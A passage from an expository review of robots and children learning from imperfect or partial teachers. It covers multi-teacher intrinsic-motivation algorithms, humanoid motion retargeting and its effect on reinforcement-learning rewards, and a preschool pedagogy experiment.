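Each robot made 8,000 movements and took a test after every 1,000. Nguyen and Oudeyer compared SGIM-ACTS with random movement, with SAGG-RIAC, and with robots that only mimicked or only emulated one teacher. SGIM-ACTS had the lowest error on both skills. Random movement and SAGG-RIAC also did well at throwing, so the throwing results reveal little about the effect of teachers. Placing error depended heavily on the strategy. It was low for robots that mimicked the correctly read placing expert or emulated either placing expert, but stayed high for robots that mimicked the misread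 expert or relied on the throwing teacher.

SGIM-ACTS's choices fit these results. It seldom mimicked the misread expert, but it emulated that expert as often as it emulated the other. It seldom asked the throwing teacher about placing. It practised alone more and more, and it ended up spending more episodes on placing than on throwing.

The equal share of emulation is unsurprising, because both placing experts demonstrated the same outcomes and an emulating robot ignores the movement. The more informative result is that the robot stopped mimicking one expert without any label marking a fault. However, it did not discover what the fault was. Two reversed signs are easy to correct, and a robot that tested for them could have gained a second good teacher to mimic. Nguyen and Oudeyer present the results mainly as plots, so the sizes of these differences are hard to state exactly.

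Another weakness of mimicry alone was that the robots' error curves stayed almost flat for both throwing and placing. Nguyen and Oudeyer attribute this to the robots requesting demonstrations in only a small part of the outcome space. The teachers had demonstrations for all of it, so here the gap in coverage came from the robots' requests.

### Why copying outcomes survived the misreading

When the robot emulated the misread expert, it copied only an angle, which means the same thing to both of them. The robot found its own movement and observed its own result. Mimicking requires the robot to copy 14 numbers, and an error in any of them can spoil the outcome.

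That cannot be the whole explanation, because the fishing robot learned well from human movements it could not reproduce. It recorded where its own hook landed, and even a badly translated cast lands somewhere on the water. The ball-placing robot also records what really happens, but a badly translated placement becomes a throw, which the robot can easily learn alone. Nguyen and Oudeyer say that demonstrations help guide exploration when the discrepancy between teacher and learner is small, and reversing the brakes creates a large one.

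Emulation has its own conditions, all of which the experiment met. The main one is that the learner must be able to reach the outcomes the teacher shows. If the throwing teacher had a much longer arm, many of its throws would be out of the robot's range, and the robot would make no progress by attempting them. SGIM-ACTS would limit these wasted attempts, since interest in those regions would fall, but the teacher would be of little use there.

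Emulation also depends on what the robot can already do. Nguyen and Oudeyer point out that a learner needs a fairly large repertoire of actions before a goal alone helps much. A robot that has never managed to stop its arm has little to build on when it tries to reach a particular angle, whereas copying a movement it has read correctly gets it there at once.

A robot could also misread the outcome. If it saw every angle as its mirror image, it would practise a real angle, but not the one the teacher meant. This would hardly matter for a robot whose goal is to learn all angles, but it would matter a great deal for one that has to put a cup on a particular shelf.

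### Deciding when to ask

A simpler relative of SGIM-ACTS has only one teacher and decides only when to consult it. This is SGIM-IM, which Nguyen and Oudeyer (2012), in *Interactive Learning Gives the Tempo to an Intrinsically Motivated Robot Learner*, tested on two tasks. Before each episode, the robot asks for a demonstration with probability

$$p=\min\left(0.9,\ \max\left(0.1,\ \frac{w_s}{w_s+w_a}\right)\right)$$

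where $w_a$ is its average recent progress when practising alone and $w_s$ is its average recent progress with the teacher, divided by the cost of asking. The limits of 0.1 and 0.9 mean that the robot never gives up on either option, however badly it has gone lately.

In the first task, the robot had to hit a puck on a simulated air hockey table so that it struck the far edge at a chosen point. An obstacle on the right made part of that edge hard to reach. The teacher's 500 demonstrations covered only a quarter of the edge, at one end, but SGIM-IM's final error was still about a tenth of SAGG-RIAC's. Most random movements miss the puck, so any demonstration of how to hit it helped, even for the other three quarters of the edge. The demonstrations were probably at the right end too, in which case this teacher resembles the one who taught the fishing robot only the hard half of the water.

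The second task was the fishing simulation with the human demonstrations. SGIM-IM asked for an average of 52 demonstrations in 5,000 movements, mostly early on. It had a lower error than a robot that received 61 at fixed intervals. (The paper reports significance at p < 0.5, presumably a misprint for 0.05.) A robot that received 162 at fixed intervals had an even lower error. Choosing when to ask therefore made each demonstration more useful, but did not make up for having a third as many.

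In principle, a robot that can stop asking should also be safer with a teacher who shows only easy things. Once the robot stops making progress on the easy half, it should rarely ask for help, so the teacher can no longer keep drawing it back to that half. Neither experiment tests this directly.

### Longer tasks on a physical arm

In *Intrinsically Motivated Open-Ended Multi-Task Learning Using Transfer Learning to Discover Task Hierarchy*, Duminy, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) extended the method to tasks with several steps. Their robot was an industrial arm at an interactive table. It could touch the table, move a blue or a green object, and produce a short sound by positioning both. It could then make the sound last by touching the table again.

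The new algorithm, SGIM-PB, also divides progress by cost, and adds another kind of demonstration. A teacher can show a *procedure*, which breaks a task into two intermediate outcomes and leaves the robot to work out the movements. For example, a procedure for producing a sound is to move the blue object to one place and the green object to another. The robot can also invent procedures.

No teacher demonstrated the lasting sound. SGIM-ACTS, which had teachers of movements for the other tasks, never produced one, but SGIM-PB did by combining the short sound with a touch on the table. This suggests that a robot may be able to fill gaps in teaching, but the result comes from a single run of each algorithm, because each run of 20,000 attempts took about a month. The lasting sound was also built entirely from parts that the robot had learned.

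SGIM-PB mostly chose the teacher who specialised in the task at hand. On the physical arm, its one clear mistake was to consult the short-sound teacher while learning to position both objects. Making short sounds and positioning both objects break down into the same steps, so the teacher's advice still helped. The algorithm measures how useful a teacher currently is to the learner, which differs slightly from how expert the teacher is.

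Procedures can pass between robots with different bodies, since they specify intermediate outcomes and contain no movements. Duminy and colleagues gave a simulated left-arm robot all the procedures that a right-arm robot had gathered in 25,000 attempts. The left-arm robot learned slightly faster for the first 500 attempts or so. After that, a left-arm robot that had started without the procedures did just as well. The robot that received the procedures also picked up the right-arm robot's inefficient choices of intermediate outcomes. For instance, it more often moved both objects when it only had to move one.

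*The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (Nguyen, 2024) reviews this line of research. One experiment in the review compared a helpful teacher with one who kept repeating demonstrations from a small set. The repetitive teacher impaired learning in a robot that chose its strategies at random, but not in one that chose them based on its progress.

### Demonstrations that are good only in parts

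All these robots judge a teacher by region and by kind of copying. But a single demonstration can be excellent for ten seconds and clumsy for the next two. *LOPAL* (Heidersberger, Jadav and Lee, 2026) therefore scores every moment of every demonstration. Its model learns how the position of the robot's hand, the stage of the task and the quality of the demonstration at that moment are related. To produce a movement, the model computes the position associated with high quality at each stage, where "high" means two standard deviations above the average for that stage. As a result, the robot mostly follows whichever demonstrator was best at each stage.

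Where no teacher did well, LOPAL draws a straight line between the good stretches on either side. The robot also slows down there and can turn on a warning light. A person can then push the arm onto a better path, and the correction becomes a new demonstration.

Heidersberger and colleagues first tested the learning part on a driving game with 15 human demonstrations, all of which contained errors. A rival method that labels each demonstration as a success or a failure therefore had only failures to learn from. It learned to avoid all of them and left the track more often than the people had. Using the local scores led to far fewer errors than averaging the demonstrations. Deleting the bad moments before averaging also helped greatly, so much of the benefit seems to come from knowing where the errors are.

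Eight people then taught a real robot arm to trace a pipe with a probe. LOPAL's learning method performed up to 27.31% better than averaging, depending on the number of demonstrations. Participants also found LOPAL less mentally demanding than the versions in which the robot moved by itself but did not signal when it needed help.

LOPAL can do this because it receives an external signal for each error, such as the car leaving the track or the probe losing contact. SGIM-ACTS needs no such signal, since it measures its own progress towards goals, but it can't identify which part of a movement was bad. A reinforcement learning method that used the same signal as a reward also learned to drive without errors, but only after about 430 extra practice episodes. That much practice is practical in a driving game but much less so on a real arm. LOPAL's straight lines are also a guess that would presumably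 fail on a sharp bend, where the robot would have to rely on the person's correction.

### What a record of progress costs, and what it misses

The robot has to spend episodes on a teacher to measure how useful that teacher is, and the number of records it keeps grows quickly with the number of teachers. Three teachers give SGIM-ACTS seven strategies, and twenty would give it 41, each with its own record in every region. A strategy whose probability has fallen to zero is tried again only in the 5% of episodes when the robot chooses at random. With seven strategies, each is chosen this way about once in 140 episodes, and with 41, about once in 820. SGIM-IM's guaranteed minimum of 10% works well for one teacher, but 41 strategies cannot each have a 10% minimum.

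The robot could divide its trials better. *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles* (2023) proves that actively choosing which teacher to sample, rather than sampling all $K$ equally, reduces the number of samples a learner needs to identify the best teacher in a given situation by a factor of order $K$. That result applies to teachers of fixed quality, but progress also depends on what the learner already knows, so the best teacher may become useless as the learner improves.

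Having few demonstrations makes the measurement unreliable. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) presents a method for estimating demonstrators' skill without labels. When all the demonstrators were poor, the estimates became less accurate as their number fell, although the resulting imitation held up. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (2025), learners consistently preferred teachers who offered low but steady rewards over those who offered much higher but more variable ones. SGIM-ACTS does not penalise variability directly, but it averages only recent episodes, so a teacher whose demonstrations seldom help, but help a lot when they do, could easily have a run of zeros and drop out.

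The algorithm can also credit progress to the wrong source. A movement the robot mimics may bring no progress in that episode, then serve as the starting point for a long stretch of successful practice alone. The algorithm credits all that success to practising alone. The robot would then undervalue the kind of teacher who helped the fishing robot most, one who shows it a way into an area that it then explores by itself.

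The most serious gap is a region that no teacher shows and the learner never tries, because it generates no records. Even a few failed attempts reveal little, since the learner makes no progress at first on either difficult or impossible goals. When SGIM-ACTS failed to produce a lasting sound, it could not have inferred from its own records that the sound was possible.

Measuring novelty instead of progress partly solves this problem. In *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025) have the learner ask for help when it reaches a situation far from those the expert has already covered. In simulated robot tasks, this cut requests by up to 96%, and the learner still matched or exceeded the expert's reward. Such a learner can notice a gap in the teaching before making any progress there, but only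 after reaching it.

A random goal can send a robot towards a neglected region only if that region is on its list of possible goals. Duminy and colleagues had put the lasting sound on that list themselves. Nguyen describes a later algorithm, CHIME, that starts without a complete list and adds a new task when the robot discovers that it can control something new. The robot still has to come across an effect before it can make that effect a goal.

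## Human motion transferred to robots with different bodies

The fishing robot's teacher demonstrated by moving a robot arm, so teacher and learner had nearly the same body. Humanoid robots that learn from recordings of people face a harder correspondence problem, because their limbs, joints and weight differ from a person's. Engineers usually deal with this before learning starts, using a program that converts the recorded human motion into a motion for the robot's body, a step called *retargeting*. A simulated robot then practises following the converted motion by reinforcement learning, and engineers load the resulting policy onto the real robot. Most of the experiments below use the Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall with 29 motorised joints.

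The learner receives only the converted motion, so any mistake in the conversion becomes part of the lesson.

### From a human pose to a robot pose

The simplest conversion copies the person's joint angles. To see why this fails, take an arm that moves in a flat plane, with an upper arm of length $a$, a forearm of length $b$ and an angle $\varphi$ inside the elbow. The distance $r$ from shoulder to hand follows from

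$$r^2=a^2+b^2-2ab\cos\varphi$$

If both segments of a person's arm are 30 cm long and the hand is 40 cm from the shoulder, the elbow angle is about 84°. A robot with 22 cm segments must open its elbow to about 131° to put its hand at the same distance. If it copies the 84°, its hand stops about 11 cm short. If the person reaches to 50 cm, the robot cannot reach that far, because its straightened arm measures only 44 cm.

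Most programs therefore match body parts in space and work out the angles afterwards. Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025), in *Retargeting Matters*, describe the steps of their own program, General Motion Retargeting (GMR). A user first pairs up key body parts, such as the person's left hand and the robot's left hand. The program rotates the human parts so that the two bodies agree in a neutral pose, and then it rescales the motion. If the person's body part is at position $p_b$ and the pelvis is at $p_{\text{root}}$, the target for the robot's body part is

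$$p_b^{\text{target}}=\frac{h}{h_{\text{ref}}}\Big[s_b\,(p_b-p_{\text{root}})+s_{\text{root}}\,p_{\text{root}}\Big]$$

Here $h$ is the person's height, $h_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference height, and $s_b$ and $s_{\text{root}}$ are scaling factors for the body part and the pelvis. Separate factors allow for a robot whose legs and arms differ from a person's by different amounts.

The program then searches for joint angles that bring the robot's parts close to their targets without exceeding the joint limits. It first matches the orientation of every part and the positions of the hands and feet, then refines the pose using all the positions. It solves each frame in turn, starting from the previous frame's solution. Finally, it shifts the whole motion up or down so that its lowest point touches the floor.

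Scaling can break a contact that the person made. While a person's foot is planted, the pelvis moves forward by some distance $\Delta$, and relative to the pelvis the foot moves back by $\Delta$. In the formula above, these two movements cancel only if their scaling factors are equal. Otherwise the foot's target moves by

$$\frac{h}{h_{\text{ref}}}\,(s_{\text{root}}-s_{\text{foot}})\,\Delta$$

If the factors are 0.9 and 0.8, the person is of the reference height and the pelvis travels 50 cm, the target slides 5 cm along the floor while the foot is supposed to carry the robot's weight.

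Objects cause more trouble, because scaling shrinks the motion but leaves the surroundings unchanged. At a scale of 0.75, hands that rested on a 76 cm table end up 19 cm below the tabletop. Hands that held the sides of a 40 cm box end up 30 cm apart, each 5 cm inside the box. A different scale doesn't solve this, because the ratio of robot to human length depends on the part of the body. Besset, Carn and colleagues (2026), in *OTRetarget*, found ratios from 0.19 to 1.18.

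Even when a good pose exists, the search can miss it. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Tracking Easy*, traced one such failure in a recording of someone smoothly raising and lowering their arms. GMR's solution reached the right shoulder joint's limit and stayed there for about 0.4 seconds, because every small change from the previous frame made the match worse. The joint angle then jumped by about 1.5 radians (86°) within 0.2 seconds.

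### How a bad conversion changes the reward

During practice, the robot earns a reward for staying close to the converted motion. A common form of this reward for one body part is

$$r=\exp(-e^2/\sigma^2)$$

where $e$ is the distance between the part and its target, and $\sigma$ sets how much error the reward tolerates. Suppose the whole converted motion is 10 cm too low, so that the feet are below the floor, and $\sigma$ is 30 cm. The robot cannot push its feet through the floor, but by bending its knees it can bring its hips and chest closer to their targets. The reward therefore favours a crouch that the person never performed. If the error is 60 cm, the reward for a normal stance is only about 0.02 and changes little with small improvements, so it gives the learner hardly any guidance.

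Penalties for impossible movements don't necessarily outweigh the reward for tracking the converted motion. In one of Zhao and colleagues' training set-ups, each of seven tracking terms has a weight of 1.0, while the penalty for unwanted contacts has a weight of 0.1. If the legs pass through each other in the converted motion, the robot is rewarded for pressing its legs together and penalized comparatively little for the collision. *SPARK* (2026) describes correcting the motion and learning the policy as becoming entangled.

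The fishing robot coped with bad translations because it recorded where its own hook landed. A tracking robot has no such check. Its score measures the distance to the converted motion, so further practice cannot reveal that the conversion was wrong. In this respect it resembles the ball-placing robot when it mimicked the teacher whose braking it had reversed.

Training also discourages the robot from exploring movements far from the reference. Like many other methods, *OmniRetarget* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) ends a practice attempt when the robot's body strays too far from the reference. This saves time on hopeless attempts, but it also keeps the robot from finding any better movement further away. Yang and colleagues relaxed the rule for a backflip off a wall. The robot's rigid foot has to meet the wall more squarely than a human foot, which bends at the arch to keep its grip.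 They therefore raised the permitted error for hands and feet from 25 to 50 cm and stopped rewarding the robot for copying the angle of the foot. The trained policy then succeeded in all five attempts on the real robot.

### The same learner with different conversions

To measure how much the conversion matters, Araújo and colleagues compared four conversions of the same 21 recordings, training a separate policy on each result with identical rewards and settings. Three of the conversions came from GMR and two other open-source programs, PHC and ProtoMotions. The fourth came from the robot's manufacturer, Unitree, which had published it without explaining its method. The recordings lasted from 5 seconds to about 2 minutes and included walking, running, dancing and kung fu. In all of them except a cartwheel, only the feet touched the ground.

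For 14 of the 21 motions, the choice of conversion method hardly mattered, and every policy succeeded at least 98% of the time. The other seven included two long dances that the robot almost never finished with PHC's conversions, while the other three methods gave success rates of 99% or more. PHC had put parts of the body under the floor, by 60 cm in one case. In a stop-and-go run, ProtoMotions had made the legs intersect, and success fell to 20%, compared with 98% for GMR. GMR's conversion of one dance had a sudden jump in the waist angle. In a second simulator that imitated real deployment, the resulting policy finished only 51% of the time, while the other three always finished.

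The policy trained on PHC's conversion of another two-minute dance nearly always succeeded, so length was not the cause. Some failures had little to do with the body. One turning motion started in a pose the robot could not safely reach from its normal stance. Skipping its first 49 frames raised the success rate from 14% to 100% with PHC's conversion and from 47% to 100% with Unitree's.

A conversion could also score well by making the motion easier, because the test compares the robot's motion with the converted motion, not with the person's. To check for this, Araújo and colleagues showed 20 people short clips and asked which conversion looked more like the original. The participants preferred GMR to PHC and ProtoMotions, and they preferred Unitree's version to GMR by a smaller margin. GMR therefore did not outscore the other open-source programs by making the motions easier.

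The researchers deliberately avoided tuning the rewards, and they expected that enough tuning could repair most of the damage. Their figures therefore show how much the conversion matters without that tuning.

Later studies extended the comparison to more bodies and more contact. Yang and colleagues trained policies on 39 difficult motions involving boxes and terrain, and on free movement. *ReActor* (Müller, Serifi and colleagues, 2026) used a large collection of recordings with the G1 and with Lima, a robot 84 cm tall. *Unified Motion Retargeting for Humanoids with Learned Point Cloud Correspondence* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested retargeting with objects, stairs and slopes. *Social Humanoid* (2026) covers physical contact between a robot and a person, and *TopoRetarget* (2026) covers robot hands. Besset and colleagues trained policies on ten clips without objects, from crawling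 to spinning on one leg.

| Study | Motion | Lowest success | Highest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Free movement | 100% | 100% |
| Besset and colleagues | Ten clips without objects | 97.2% | 98.8% |
| Müller and colleagues | Large collection, G1 | 89.9% | 97.5% |
| Müller and colleagues | Large collection, Lima | 79.9% | 95.1% |
| Cao and colleagues | Pushing an object | 99.9% | 100% |
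| Cao and colleagues | Carrying an object | 82.9% | 99.3% |
| Cao and colleagues | Stairs | 11.0% | 43.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | Climbing and crawling on terrain | 51.8% | 94.7% |
| Yang and colleagues | Carrying boxes | 3.9% | 82.2% |
| *Social Humanoid* | Close contact with a person | 62% | 97% |
| *TopoRetarget* | Spinning a pen in the hand | under 47.5% | 87.5% |

The conversion matters much more when the task involves contact other than the robot's feet on the floor. In free movement, a body mismatch mostly reduces accuracy and lengthens training. Besset and colleagues' two sets of policies succeeded almost equally often, but the set trained on the better conversion reached the other's final accuracy after a fifth of the training. *Fast Motion Retargeting Pipeline for Scalable Humanoid Robot Learning* (2026) likewise reports broadly similar success for three conversions of ordinary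 recordings. Acrobatics are an exception. In *Shooting for Contact* (2026), only one of the compared methods produced a backflip that the robot could learn to perform consistently.

Yang and colleagues' results also show that contact can fail in more than one way. GMR kept the hands in contact with the box 99% of the time, more than any other program, but often by putting them inside the box, as deep as 8.5 cm on average. PHC's hands went less deep, and its policies succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 51% for GMR. On terrain, however, PHC lost more than half of the contacts, and its success rate was 53%, compared with 79% for GMR.

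These rankings deserve some caution because the research teams were mostly testing their own programs against rivals they had tuned less carefully, and their own program usually won. OmniRetarget came first in Yang and colleagues' tests, but it also produced the 11% result on stairs in Cao and colleagues' tests and the 80% result on Lima, where it did worse than GMR. Lima is about half a person's height but nearly as wide, which probably caused problems for OmniRetarget's scaling. Some samples are also small. The terrain results of 95%, 79% and 53% would match 18, 15 and 10 successes in 19 motions, so the best two programs may differ by only three motions. The evidence that contact makes conversion harder is stronger than the evidence that any one program is best.

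### Keeping the goal and freeing the movement

A different approach is to pass on less of the demonstration. In *SMR*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of training simulated robots to reproduce human motion. In one, the robot followed joint angles computed by GMR. In the other, it received only targets for 15 points on its body and found its own joint angles by practising under simulated physics. On average, the robot's body was 8.2 cm from the targets with the prescribed angles and 2.8 cm without them. Both groups almost never collided with themselves, so physics alone had removed that error. The first group's limbs were still misplaced because it was rewarded for following GMR's path.

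Gu and colleagues then trained a converter on each group of motions and gave the converted motions to one fixed controller. The controller completed 93% of 400 motions from the first converter and 97% from the second, compared with 90% from GMR itself.

Besset and colleagues also let the program change the object's path, which often matters less than where the object ends up. When a person lifts a large box overhead, a shorter robot may be unable to reach the same height. If the program keeps the box on its recorded path, the robot's posture gets worse and its feet come off the floor. When the program could also move the box, it shifted the box by 12 cm on average, and the robot's feet stayed on the floor.

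Human2Sim2Robot goes further and drops almost all of the person's movement. Lum, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap with Sim-to-Real RL using One Human Demonstration*, start from a single video of a person handling an object, and teach the task to a robot arm with a four-fingered hand. The robot practises in simulation and earns

$$r_t=\exp\Big(-\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{3}\lVert k_i^{\text{goal}}-k_i\rVert\Big)$$

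where $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ are three points attached to the object, the goal points show where they were in the video at that moment, and $\alpha$ sets how strict the comparison is. Three points are enough to capture both the object's position and its orientation. The reward ignores the hand entirely, which makes this emulation.

A reward of this kind gives little guidance until the robot touches the object. Lum and colleagues therefore also use the position of the person's hand in the video just before the object moves. They convert this single pose to the robot's hand, and the robot starts practicing from there. An error in the conversion does limited harm, because the robot can move away from the starting pose without losing reward. The resulting policies poured from a pitcher, pivoted a box against a wall and put a plate in a dish rack. They did 55% better than replaying the demonstrated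 movement adjusted for the object's position, and 68% better than imitation learning on variations of the demonstration.

The person's habits still have some influence on what the robot learns. Lum and colleagues intend the starting pose to lead the robot to a strategy like the person's, so if a four-fingered hand would do better with a grip that no person uses, the robot is presumably less likely to find it.

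Longer tasks need more guidance. In *DexMachina*, Mandi, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained six kinds of robot hand to work in pairs on objects with moving parts. A robot that has to lift a box and then open its lid must move one hand to the lid while the other holds the box alone. Most early attempts end when the robot drops the box, before it can practise opening the lid. Rewards for the object's motion, the hands' motion and the contacts were sometimes enough for short tasks, but not for tasks like this.

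Mandi and colleagues' solution is to let the simulator carry the object at first. Virtual springs pull it along the demonstrated path while the robot's hands learn to copy the person's movements and contacts. Whenever the average of every reward passes a threshold, the program weakens the springs, until the hands must move the object unaided. The rewards for copying have much smaller weights than the reward for moving the object. While the springs are strong, the object reward is nearly guaranteed, so the robot earns more by copying the person. As the springs weaken, it gains more by keeping the object on course, and it can give up any part of the human movement that its hands cannot use. Mandi and colleagues report that training with the springs clearly outperformed using the same rewards without them.

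Rewarding the object's motion also prevents a failure that a reward for the robot's movement can hide. *DynaRetarget* (2026) describes policies that may keep imitating the robot's part of a motion after they have lost control of the object. Such policies would still score well on movement alone. A policy can also match the movement less closely and still succeed at the task. In Cao and colleagues' pushing task, policies trained on the poorer conversion had joint errors about 66% larger than the others, but still moved the object successfully 99.9% of the time. Many different movements will push an object, so the mismatch did little harm.

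A robot can fail at a task even when the converted motion has good contacts. Besset and colleagues converted a recording of someone lifting a box onto a table, and their program preserved most of the contacts. With standard rewards, the robot succeeded in 2% of attempts. Adding rewards for the box's speed and for pressing on it at the right times raised this to 48% in simulation, and the policy completed six of eight attempts on the real robot.

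### Learning from actions the robot does not have

In the examples so far, the robot could attempt some version of each movement. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis's learner moves only diagonally, so it cannot take any of its expert's steps up, down, left or right. Earlier work on this kind of imitation had assumed that the learner and the expert could take the same actions. When that assumption fails, the whole set of demonstrations misleads a learner that tries to match each step.

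Looking more than one step ahead can make an expert's demonstrations usable by a learner that moves differently. On a chessboard, for example, an expert that moves one square horizontally or vertically changes colour with every step, while a learner that moves only diagonally stays on its starting colour. If both start on the same square, the learner can never reach the expert's next square, but it can reach the one after that. It needs one move if the expert goes up and then right, and two if the expert goes up twice. In experiments with different action sets, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis found that their algorithm learned up to 64% faster than the baselines.

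The method works because the expert passes through states that the learner can also reach. A short-armed robot watching a person take a cup from a high shelf may have no such state to aim for.

### Large collections of human motion

More data can correct conversion errors that vary randomly between recordings, but not errors that are the same each time. Zhao and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this. They trained a neural network to convert human motion, first on a large set of GMR's conversions and then on about 30,000 motions that simulated robots had performed. On new recordings, GMR produced 56 sudden jumps in joint angle, while the network produced 2 after the first stage of training. The size of the training set was not the only reason, because the researchers had also removed clips with jumps from it. But the network still put at least one joint at or near its limit in 39%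 of frames, close to GMR's 43%. The second stage reduced this to 17%, using a set about a tenth the size of the first.

The choice of conversion also affects results when one policy learns from a very large collection. Cao and colleagues trained a general controller on the BONES-SEED collection and found that their conversions gave roughly 10% better results than the published ones. Their program started from recordings that kept each actor's own proportions, which may explain part of the gain. When the controller also received the original human motion, the two sets performed about equally. Access to the original motion seems to have made up for flaws in the converted version, which more converted data alone had not done.

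Large collections also have gaps in coverage, some of them caused by body mismatch. Gu and colleagues kept a motion only if a simulated robot could complete it and pass a series of physical checks. About 97% of the motions from a collection of walking and running styles passed, but only 61% of those from the far more varied BONES-SEED. Müller and colleagues left out recordings in which people handled objects. Zhao and colleagues removed clips in which the feet averaged more than 10 cm above the ground, which excludes people sitting or lying on furniture missing from the recording. Each filter is reasonable, since a bad example can do harm, but together they leave a learner with a lot of walking and much less of the sitting, leaning and carrying where the robot's body causes the most trouble.

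Video could supply many more examples of such contact, but a program must first reconstruct the person's movement from the images, which adds errors. Cao and colleagues took the stair motions in their tests from videos made by a generative model. Even with the better conversion, the robot failed on the stairs more than half the time.

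## Preschoolers who are shown one function of a toy

None of the robots described so far had a model of why its teacher showed one thing and not another. The fishing robot neglected the undemonstrated half of the water because of how it scored its own progress. Young children seem to consider the teacher's choice and infer that a helpful adult would have shown them if the toy could do more. This gives them an additional reason to leave things untried.

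Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, turned this idea into a mathematical model and tested it on four- and five-year-olds. The toy they used had four hidden functions, and an adult showed only one.

### What a lesson implies about the things it leaves out

The learner in the model starts with some degree of belief $P_L(h)$ in each hypothesis $h$ about the toy. After seeing a demonstration $d$, the learner updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule:

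$$P_L(h\mid d)\propto P(d\mid h)\,P_L(h)$$

The term $P(d\mid h)$ is the probability of seeing this demonstration if $h$ is true, and it depends on where the demonstration came from. Someone who doesn't know how a toy works will try its parts more or less at random. If pulling a tube happens to make a squeak, the learner finds out something about the tube but nothing about the other parts. The learner may well think that most parts of a toy do nothing, but the squeak doesn't make that any more likely.

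A knowledgeable, helpful teacher doesn't pick parts at random. Bonawitz and colleagues assume that such a teacher favours demonstrations that leave the learner with a strong belief in the truth:

$$P_T(d\mid h)\propto P_L(h\mid d)$$

A learner who assumes pedagogical sampling uses this $P_T(d\mid h)$ in the first formula. The teacher's choice and the learner's reaction now depend on each other, so we can start with the learner's reaction to a random demonstration and then apply the two formulas in turn.

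Suppose a toy certainly squeaks and is equally likely to have a light or not. A teacher can show the squeak alone or both functions. If a child sees somebody set off the squeak by accident, the probability the child assigns to a light stays at 0.5.

Now take a teacher whose toy does both. Showing only the squeak would leave the child's belief in the truth at 0.5, while showing both functions would raise it to 1. The teacher chooses in proportion to these numbers and so shows the squeak alone one time in three. A teacher whose toy only squeaks has nothing else to show and does this every time. When the child sees the squeak alone, the belief in a light is therefore

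$$\frac{0.5\times\frac13}{0.5\times\frac13+0.5\times 1}=0.25$$

A teacher who foresees this reaction will be more reluctant to show only the squeak, since the child's belief in the truth would then be just 0.25. The teacher of a two-function toy now chooses between showing the squeak alone and showing both functions in the ratio 0.25 to 1, so she shows the squeak alone one time in five, and the child's belief in a light falls to 1/6, or about 0.17. Another round lowers it to 0.125. After $n$ rounds it is $1/(2n+2)$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. Preschoolers presumably don't calculate this, and Bonawitz and colleagues tested only the direction of the prediction, which is the same after every round.

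The result changes a lot if the child has doubts about the teacher. Suppose there is an even chance that the teacher knows only about the squeak and simply shows it. If the toy does light up, the child will then see the squeak alone with probability $\frac12\times1+\frac12\times\frac13=\frac23$, and one round of reasoning gives

$$\frac{0.5\times\frac23}{0.5\times\frac23+0.5\times 1}=0.4$$

Further rounds hardly change the belief. If a teacher who knows about the light takes the child's doubts into account, the belief settles at about 0.39. It stays at 0.5 if the child is certain that the teacher doesn't know about the light, or sees the teacher rush off before finishing.

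Bonawitz and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a toy with many parts, few of which do anything. Working parts are more surprising than inert ones, so a teacher conveys more by showing them. The child can then treat every part the teacher did not show as inert.

### Four introductions to the same toy

The researchers built their toy from coloured plastic pipes. Pulling a yellow tube out of a purple one made a squeak. A button hidden inside one end of a blue tube lit up the other end, a yellow pad played notes, and two black tubes contained mirrors in which children could see their faces reversed.

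The participants were 85 children at a science museum. An experimenter taught 25 of them by saying, "I'm going to show you how my toy works", pulling the tube to make it squeak, and doing it again. Another 20 got the same demonstration, but the experimenter then broke off, having supposedly forgotten to write something down. With the next 20, the experimenter pretended to have just found the toy, set off the squeak as if by accident, and repeated it in apparent surprise. The experimenter didn't demonstrate the squeak to the last 20. The experimenter encouraged every child to figure out how the toy worked and left them to play for as long as they liked.

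| Introduction | Playing time | Kinds of action | Share of time on the squeaker | Other functions found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught | 119 s | 4.00 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted | 180 s | 5.30 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Naive adult | 133 s | 5.90 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 s | 6.15 | – | 1.15 |

On average, the taught children tried about 30% fewer kinds of action than the other groups and found about 40% fewer of the toy's other functions. They also stopped sooner, which alone would reduce both numbers, so Bonawitz and colleagues separately counted the actions in the first minute. The taught children still tried fewer kinds, 3.16 compared with 3.75 to 4.90 in the other groups.

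All the differences between the taught group and the average of the other groups were statistically significant. Bonawitz and colleagues also concluded from this that the other groups did not differ from one another, but this comparison cannot show that, and the table suggests that some did. Children who saw the naive adult played for nearly as short a time as the taught children. The interrupted children spent more of their time on the squeaker than those who saw the accident, and in the first minute they tried only about 0.6 more kinds of action than the taught children.

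The interrupted children are the closest comparison, because both groups saw the same lesson until the experimenter remembered something else to do. Some of the interrupted children may have thought the lesson was essentially over by then. In the model, a child who is unsure whether the lesson was over should fall between the two extremes.

The taught children did not necessarily learn less than they would have with no teacher, because the count of functions found leaves out the squeak. If we add it for everyone who saw it, the taught children knew about 1.7 functions, the interrupted children 2.3 and those with the naive adult 2.2. The children who saw no demonstration knew between 1.15 and 2.15, depending on how many found the squeak for themselves. So the taught children may have learned about as much from the demonstration as they missed by exploring less. The loss is much clearer when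 they are compared with children who saw the same squeak without any suggestion that this was how the toy worked.

### Overhearing a lesson

Some developmental psychologists, notably Gergely Csibra and György Gergely, think that children have special ways of learning that an adult triggers by making eye contact or using the child's name. In Bonawitz and colleagues' model, such signals matter only as clues that somebody chose the demonstration to teach. A child should therefore be able to draw the same conclusion from a lesson meant for someone else, as long as that person starts with beliefs similar to the child's. The same conclusion may not follow from a lesson meant for an adult, who probably knows other things about toys, because the teacher might leave out whatever an adult would find obvious or dull.

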